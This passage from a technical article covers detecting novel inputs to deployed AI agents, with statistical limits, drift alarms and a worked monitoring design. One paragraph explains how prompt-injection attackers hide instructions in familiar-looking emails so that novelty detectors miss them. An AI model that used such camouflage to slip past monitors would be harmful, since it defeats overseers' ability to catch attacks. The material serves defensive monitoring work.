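3. Set the threshold high enough that, with a chosen confidence, at most a fraction α of correct trajectories will ever exceed it.

Each trajectory contributes one number, so its steps can depend on one another in any way, but the trajectories must be independent draws from the same distribution. Reaching 95% confidence requires at least 29 correct trajectories if α is 10% and 299 if α is 1%, by the same calculation as for labelled novel larvae.

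On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the method with α at 40% caught 78% of failing trajectories at a false alarm rate of 31%. A fixed cut-off on the raw verifier scores caught 84%, but at a false alarm rate of 60%. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two classes would limit missed failures instead. Doing this for novelty would require a sample of labelled novel trajectories.

Requests are the better unit for learning what users ask for, because they come before the agent acts. Whole trajectories are suitable for triggering an alarm, because they include what the agent encountered after the request.

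### A known sample when the training data are secret

Outsiders rarely know what an agent's training data contained, and even the developer would have to decide which data count, since models are trained in several stages. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) also describes inputs that are new only as a combination, such as a medical question that involves an unfamiliar patient group, a recent guideline and an unseen format.

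*LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates the mix of subject areas in a model's undisclosed training data from the text the model generates. This estimate might help a company choose a reference set, but a company that knows a tenth of the data was code still can't tell whether the data included a particular programming tool.

The practical choice is again a reference set, here trajectories on tasks the company has tested. If the company wants to know whether its testing covered real use, the share of deployment trajectories outside this set may be more useful than the share outside the training data.

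### Dataset usage inference

In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues used mixture proportion estimation to directly estimate how much of a dataset a model was trained on. They tested this in June 2026 on five image generators, where they could check the answers, but have not tested it on language models.

The clean sample here contains images that the model was *not* trained on, and the unlabelled sample is the disputed dataset. The unknown share is the fraction of that dataset used in training. Pixels alone don't show whether an image was used, so the method describes each image by how the generator responds to it, for example how well the generator predicts it. Models tend to do slightly better on images they were trained on.

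In a real dispute, it is hard to get a clean sample of images not used in training, so Łapacz and colleagues make one by having a different kind of generator paraphrase the disputed images. The generator leaves traces in these synthetic images, which can give an estimator false evidence of training. They therefore pass the disputed images through the same generator's encoder and decoder, so that both samples carry similar traces.

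The table gives the range of average errors, in percentage points, over the five generators and four estimators. The disputed sets held 1,000 images.

| Clean sample | Smallest average error | Largest average error |
|---|---|---|
| Real unused images | 3.6 | 17.4 |
| Synthetic images | 5.9 | 24.9 |
| Synthetic images, disputed set re-encoded | 5.8 | 27.9 |

In the researchers' table, re-encoding reduced the average error in 4 of the 20 pairings of generator and estimator and increased it in 15. These results give little support to their claim that re-encoding recovers most of the lost accuracy on the four generators that build images piece by piece.

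More data reduced the error only in some cases. With synthetic images and re-encoding, AlphaMax's error on one generator fell from 22.4 points with 100 images to 7.7 with 2,000. On the fifth generator, a diffusion model, the error rose from 26.5 to 30.3, so it is bias. With synthetic images alone, the method tended to overestimate small shares. The tests did not include a share of zero.

The method takes about 43 minutes of computing on one processor, compared with more than 1,500 hours for a method that trains an imitation of the model. But its error of 4 to 28 points is too large to measure a share of 1%. It also counts an input as used only if that exact input was in the training data. A user's request to fix a bug in a new file would not have been, however familiar the task, so nearly every deployment input would count as unused.

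### What the detector looks at

A detector's representation of its inputs can lower π_min, just as reducing inputs to scores can. For example, if the representation includes only the names of the tools an agent calls, the detector will miss familiar tools used for an unfamiliar purpose.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, studied agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers. They treated each step, meaning the user's instruction and the current screenshot, as one input. They first tested five existing detectors, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs. The best detector on each platform still accepted 49% of novel inputs on phones, 46% on computers and 32% on web browsers. If 1% of inputs were novel, roughly nine in ten alarms from those detectors would be false.

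Their own detector takes the agent's internal representation of each input and measures its distance from the average familiar input. The distances for familiar inputs form clusters, and the detector flags any input whose distance falls outside all of them. It classified every input correctly on five of eight datasets, and its lowest accuracy on the other three was 89.5%.

Those results depended heavily on the model that supplied the representation. On the phone data, accuracy was 99.8% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 33.1% with OS-Atlas-Base-7B. The novel inputs also came from different datasets than the familiar ones, so the detector may partly have responded to how the screenshots were made. The detector also uses only an input's distance from the centre, so it will treat a novel input as familiar if it lies as far from the centre as a familiar cluster.

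Other systems leave information out on purpose. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compares the situation facing a language model with a pool of familiar situations but ignores the list of options, so a new option alone doesn't count as drift. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system for an application with hundreds of millions of users. To protect privacy, the system uses structured summaries of the queries and never their text.

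Whatever the company chooses, it should keep the model that produces the representation fixed. Otherwise an update to that model would change the scores of familiar inputs and make them look novel.

### Novelty and failure

Changes in what users ask for can greatly reduce an LLM's performance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examined 192 real cases in which prompts changed over time, between user groups or between regions. Even moderate shifts were accompanied by large drops in performance, and the average loss was 73%.

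But measuring novelty is not the same as measuring failure. Wu, Cheng and colleagues found that an agent tended to succeed more often on familiar inputs far from the centre of the cluster pattern. Similarly, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that a change in a model's predictions can be seen without labels but doesn't establish that the model has got worse.

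Most work on anomalous trajectories is about detecting errors. *TrajAD* introduces a dataset of more than 60,000 trajectories, half of which contain an inserted error. General-purpose models of up to 8 billion parameters, used without extra training, had recall between 28% and 70%. A model trained for this task reached 82%. The trained model's results suggest a false alarm rate of about 17%, so if 1% of trajectories were anomalous, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports better scores and a response time of 32 milliseconds, also on synthetic data.

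Error detection may carry over to new kinds of task. The researchers trained a detector without any tasks set in a simulated physical environment, then tested it on those tasks. It did almost as well as a detector trained on them (83.1 against 83.8 on a combined measure of accuracy), but was much worse at identifying which step went wrong (38% against 53%). A company mainly worried about failures could therefore monitor for them directly, without first measuring how novel the inputs are.

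### Dependent steps

The earlier methods treat inputs as independent draws, but neighbouring steps in a trajectory have the same task, files and user. For n steps in runs of length m, with correlation r between steps in the same run, the effective sample size for an average is

n / [1 + (m − 1)r].

With 10,000 steps in runs of 50 and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 10,000/15.7, or about 637. The standard error is about four times what a team would calculate by treating the steps as independent. The allowance for noise in the earlier lower limits, 1.36 points for 10,000 inputs, would grow to roughly 5.4 points, more than enough to hide a share of 1%.

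Lengthening the trajectories would barely help. These 10,000 steps come from 200 trajectories, and the effective sample size would never exceed 200/0.3, or 667, however long those trajectories were. One step from each of 637 trajectories would be as informative as all 10,000 steps. The recall theorem already required 34.6 million inputs per sample at a 1% share, and the same adjustment raises that to about 540 million steps. This figure is only a rough guide, because the theorem's proof assumes independence.

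Dependence between steps also makes held-out data less reliable. Suppose a team trains a known-versus-deployment classifier and splits the steps at random. Steps from one trajectory land in both the training and held-out sets, so the classifier can learn a project's name in training and recognise it in the held-out steps, which makes familiar work on that project look novel. The team should split by trajectory, or by customer if one customer sends many similar tasks. Yan and colleagues keep related trajectories together when they divide their data.

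### Inputs that the agent creates

An agent's actions determine much of what it reads next. Suppose 10% of steps in the known sample show an error message. Users' requests stay the same, but an update makes the agent retry failed commands more often, and the figure rises to 20%. The share of other steps falls from 90% to 80%, so the lowest ratio of new share to old is 80/90, and a basic estimator gives a novel share of 11%.

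*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several sources of such drift, including the model, its tools, its document retrieval system, and user feedback. It suggests testing for a change in how each interaction depends on the past, which is harder than testing for a change in the overall mix. A company can avoid part of the problem by collecting a new known sample after each update to the agent or its tools.

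The alarm can also distort the data. If it stops a trajectory at the first novel step, the log contains one novel step where there might have been 40, so the measured share of novel steps falls as soon as the company switches the alarm on.

### Bursts and attackers

Novel inputs often arrive together, when a large customer joins or a popular program changes its interface. Wu, Cheng and colleagues mention system upgrades and newly installed apps as regular sources of change. A monthly novel share of 1% could mean 1% every day, or 30% on one day and nothing on the other 29. In the second case, the monthly average would greatly understate the novel share on the next day like that.

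Attackers have a reason to make their inputs look familiar. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions for the agent in material it will read, such as an ordinary-looking email. If the email resembles thousands of harmless ones, κ(N|K) is close to 1, and π_min is close to zero however many such emails arrive. A low estimate is therefore not evidence that attacks are rare. Reviewers who read the emails might still find the hidden instructions.

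### Following the share over time

The simplest way to monitor an agent is to repeat the estimate on each week's inputs. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), on detecting AI-written text as writing changes, uses Best Bin Estimation and (TED)ⁿ, which could be applied to each week's batch. Estimating over a shorter period shows changes sooner but is noisier, while a longer period averages out a brief burst of unfamiliar inputs.

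A 95% confidence limit applies to a single window planned in advance. If a team computes one limit a week for 52 independent weeks, there is a 93% chance that at least one is wrong. To have 95% confidence for the whole year, the team can divide the permitted 5% error by 52 and use a 99.9% limit each week.

*Confidence sequences* let a team check the estimate as often as it likes. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after each label, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true share. One way to build it is to treat each candidate value of the share as setting the odds for a bet, and to bet against that value on every label. If the value is correct, the chance that the bettor ever multiplies the initial stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval contains every value against which the bettor has not yet reached 20 times the stake. This version assumes that the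 share is constant. Other versions allow it to vary and cover its average so far, but their intervals are wider. Both kinds need labels to give an upper limit on the share.

*Conformal test martingales* apply the same betting idea without labels. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a bettor who wagers on each new conformal p-value. One of the bets multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.5 − p. If nothing has changed, p is uniform and the multiplier averages 1. If small p-values become common, wealth can grow. While nothing changes, the chance that wealth ever reaches c times the starting amount is at most 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 times the starting amount has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

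This guarantee concerns change of any kind, and the bettor's wealth doesn't estimate the novel share. A harmless shift can set off the alarm, such as an increase in young patients whose risk is easy for a medical model to predict. Prinster and colleagues reweight the data to adapt to mild shifts like this. Their theory requires that, given the collection of past observations, the next one does not depend on their order, a condition that earlier versions omitted. Steps in a trajectory violate this condition because the next screen depends on the last click. Whole trajectories are much more likely to satisfy it.

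When novelty is rare, a bet that pays out only on very small p-values does better than one that always uses the multiplier 1.5 − p. Even with a perfect detector, which gives every novel input a p-value near zero, a bettor using that multiplier would lose money in the long run unless more than about 10% of inputs were novel.

A bettor can also lose almost all its wealth during a quiet month before a change occurs, leaving little to grow. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure solves this by starting a new bettor with each input and adding up all the bettors' wealth. This weakens the guarantee. If the alarm threshold is c, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c inputs.

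### A monitoring design, from sample to alarm

Suppose a company's agent completes 10,000 tasks a month, about 333 a day. The results below are invented, but the limits follow from them.

1. **Define "known".** The company writes a list of task types, tools and websites that it has tested. A trajectory is novel if any step involves something off the list.
2. **Collect the known sample.** In a pilot, users can choose only tasks on the list. The company keeps 4,000 trajectories, trains the detector on half and holds out the rest.
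3. **Set the threshold.** Each trajectory's score is the highest score of any of its steps. The company flags trajectories that score above the 13th-highest of the 2,000 held-out ones. By the procedure from Sadhuka and colleagues, the false alarm rate is then at most 1%, with 95% confidence.
4. **Review.** People label every flagged trajectory and, each day, 20 random trajectories from those that raised no flag. This is the audit sample, and it takes about 25 reviews a day.
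5. **Watch for change.** A Shiryaev–Roberts procedure bets that more than 2% of trajectories are being flagged. Each flag multiplies a bettor's wealth by 2.5, and each trajectory without a flag multiplies it by 0.969. The alarm sounds when total wealth reaches 20,000.

In the first month the detector flags 150 trajectories. Before anyone reviews them, the unlabelled counts show only that at least 0.3% of trajectories are novel. Reviewers then find that 85 of the 150 are novel, so at least 0.85% of the month's trajectories are novel.

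They also find 2 novel trajectories among the 600 without flags. If the same rate holds across all 9,850 without flags, about 33 were missed. The estimated total is then 118 novel trajectories, so the novel share is about 1.2% and recall is 85/118, or 72%. The 95% upper limit on the number missed is about 103, which corresponds to an upper limit of 1.9% on the novel share and a lower limit of 45% on recall.

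| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | At most 1% | Guaranteed with 95% confidence, if known tasks look as they did in the pilot |
| Novel share from unlabelled counts | At least 0.3% | Guaranteed with 90% confidence, on the same condition and if trajectories are independent |
| Novel share after review | 1.2% | Estimate |
| Upper limit on the novel share | 1.9% | Guaranteed with 95% confidence for that month, if the labels are right |
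| Recall | 72% | Estimate |
| Lower limit on recall | 45% | Guaranteed on the same terms as the upper limit |
| Average wait for a false change alarm | At least 20,000 trajectories, or 60 days | Guaranteed, if each trajectory's chance of a flag stays at or below 2% whatever came before |
| Time to notice a rise to 5% flagged | About 600 trajectories, or two days | Estimate |

The limits from the review don't require independent trajectories or a matching pilot, because the company chooses at random which trajectories to label. But they are valid only for a single planned check at the end of the month. If the company wanted limits it could consult on any day, one confidence sequence would give an upper limit of about 2.3% on the novel share and a lower limit of 37% on recall, provided the missed share stayed constant.

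The change alarm is insensitive to small rises in the novel share. With these bets, wealth grows steadily only if more than about 3.3% of trajectories are flagged. At the estimated recall, the novel share would have to rise from 1.2% to nearly 4% before the company could count on an alarm. Bets that are more sensitive to small rises would take longer to trigger an alarm.

A new kind of task that the detector scores as ordinary would never set off the change alarm. If it made up 1% of trajectories, the 20 daily audits would have a 95% chance of including at least one example within 15 days. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a way to speed this up by combining a few human labels with many from another model. In its tests with a question-answering model, this raised alarms sooner after performance declined, and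 more accurate labelling models gave tighter limits. For novelty, the labelling model would have to recognise tasks outside the company's list, and the human labels would show how often it missed them.
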